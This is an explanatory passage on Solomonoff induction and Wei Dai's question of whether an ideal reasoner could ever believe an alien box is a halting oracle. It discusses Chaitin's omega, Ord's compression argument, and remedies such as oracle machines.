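In 2005 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked in an online discussion what such a reasoner would do if aliens came to Earth and offered to sell a halting oracle. Friedman's story about a crystal ball raises the question of how people could test such a device, but no test could convince this reasoner. Solomonoff's prior gives each series the probability that a coin-tossing machine would print it. De Leeuw and his coauthors proved in 1956 that such a machine has no chance of printing an uncomputable sequence chosen in advance. The hypothesis that the oracle will answer every halting question correctly therefore starts with probability zero, and no evidence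 can raise that probability. People seem able to imagine evidence that would convince them, which Dai took as a sign that the prior leaves out something about good reasoning.

Oddly, the reasoner would be very good at predicting the box's answers. By Ord's trick, someone who knows how many of the first million programs halt can work out which ones do. That number and the number one million each take twenty binary digits to write. With marks to separate them, a program of about sixty digits, plus a fixed length for its instructions, can print all million answers. The prior therefore gives the whole series a probability of at least about one in 2⁶⁰, divided by a fixed factor. Each time the box gives an answer that the reasoner thought less likely than not, the probability of the series at least halves. So apart from a fixed allowance, this can happen only about sixty times in a million answers.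 The reasoner would explain the box by one program after another, each of which would eventually fail, and would never conclude that the box was an oracle.

A variant of the story removes this advantage. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, omega, as the probability that a universal machine halts when its program comes from coin tosses. (The machine has to recognise for itself where each program ends.) The first n binary digits of omega settle the halting problem for all programs of up to n digits:

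1. Run all programs side by side, and whenever one with ℓ digits halts, add 1/2^ℓ to a running total.
2. Stop when the total reaches the number formed by the first n digits of omega.
3. No other program of up to n digits will ever halt, because its contribution would push the total above omega.

Unlike a list of halting answers, omega's digits cannot be compressed, so no program much shorter than n digits can print the first n of them. If the aliens' box prints omega, Solomonoff's prior therefore gives the first n digits a probability of 1/2ⁿ to within a fixed factor, the same as for fair coin tosses. The reasoner on average predicts each new digit no better than by guessing, and never comes to believe that the digits mean anything.

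### Whether the reasoner loses anything

The usual reply to Dai is that this disbelief does almost no harm. The prior predicts nearly as well as any computable reasoner, and a computable person could not predict the next digit of omega even if they believed the aliens. The believer might use the digits to learn that a certain program will still be running next year, but the ideal reasoner has unlimited time and could learn this by running the program. The two differ only over claims such as "this program will never halt", which no observation can confirm.

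This is a strong reply if the purpose of belief is to predict observations. It is weaker if we also want to know whether the axioms of set theory are consistent, since someone with good reason to trust the box could learn this from it. The guarantee also holds only against computable rivals. Someone with a second box could predict every digit of omega and win bets against Solomonoff's reasoner forever. To be sure Solomonoff's reasoner does as well as any other possible reasoner, we would already have to know that no such boxes exist and that people are computable.

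One could instead add the missing hypothesis. Suppose the reasoner gives a probability of 1 per cent to the claim that the box prints omega and divides the other 99 per cent according to Solomonoff's prior. After 100 correct digits, the old prior gives the output a probability of about one in 10³⁰, apart from the fixed factor, while the new hypothesis gives it a probability of 1. Unless the factor is enormous, the reasoner is now almost certain that the box is genuine. In practice, updating in this way requires knowing the correct digits, and in 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu calculated only the first 64 for one particular machine.

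A more general remedy is to replace the universal Turing machine in Solomonoff's definition with a universal O-machine that has a halting oracle. The new reasoner could come to believe in the aliens' box. But no machine with a halting oracle can solve the halting problem for machines with that same oracle, so if the aliens returned with a box that could, the new reasoner would never believe in it. The same problem arises with each stronger oracle.
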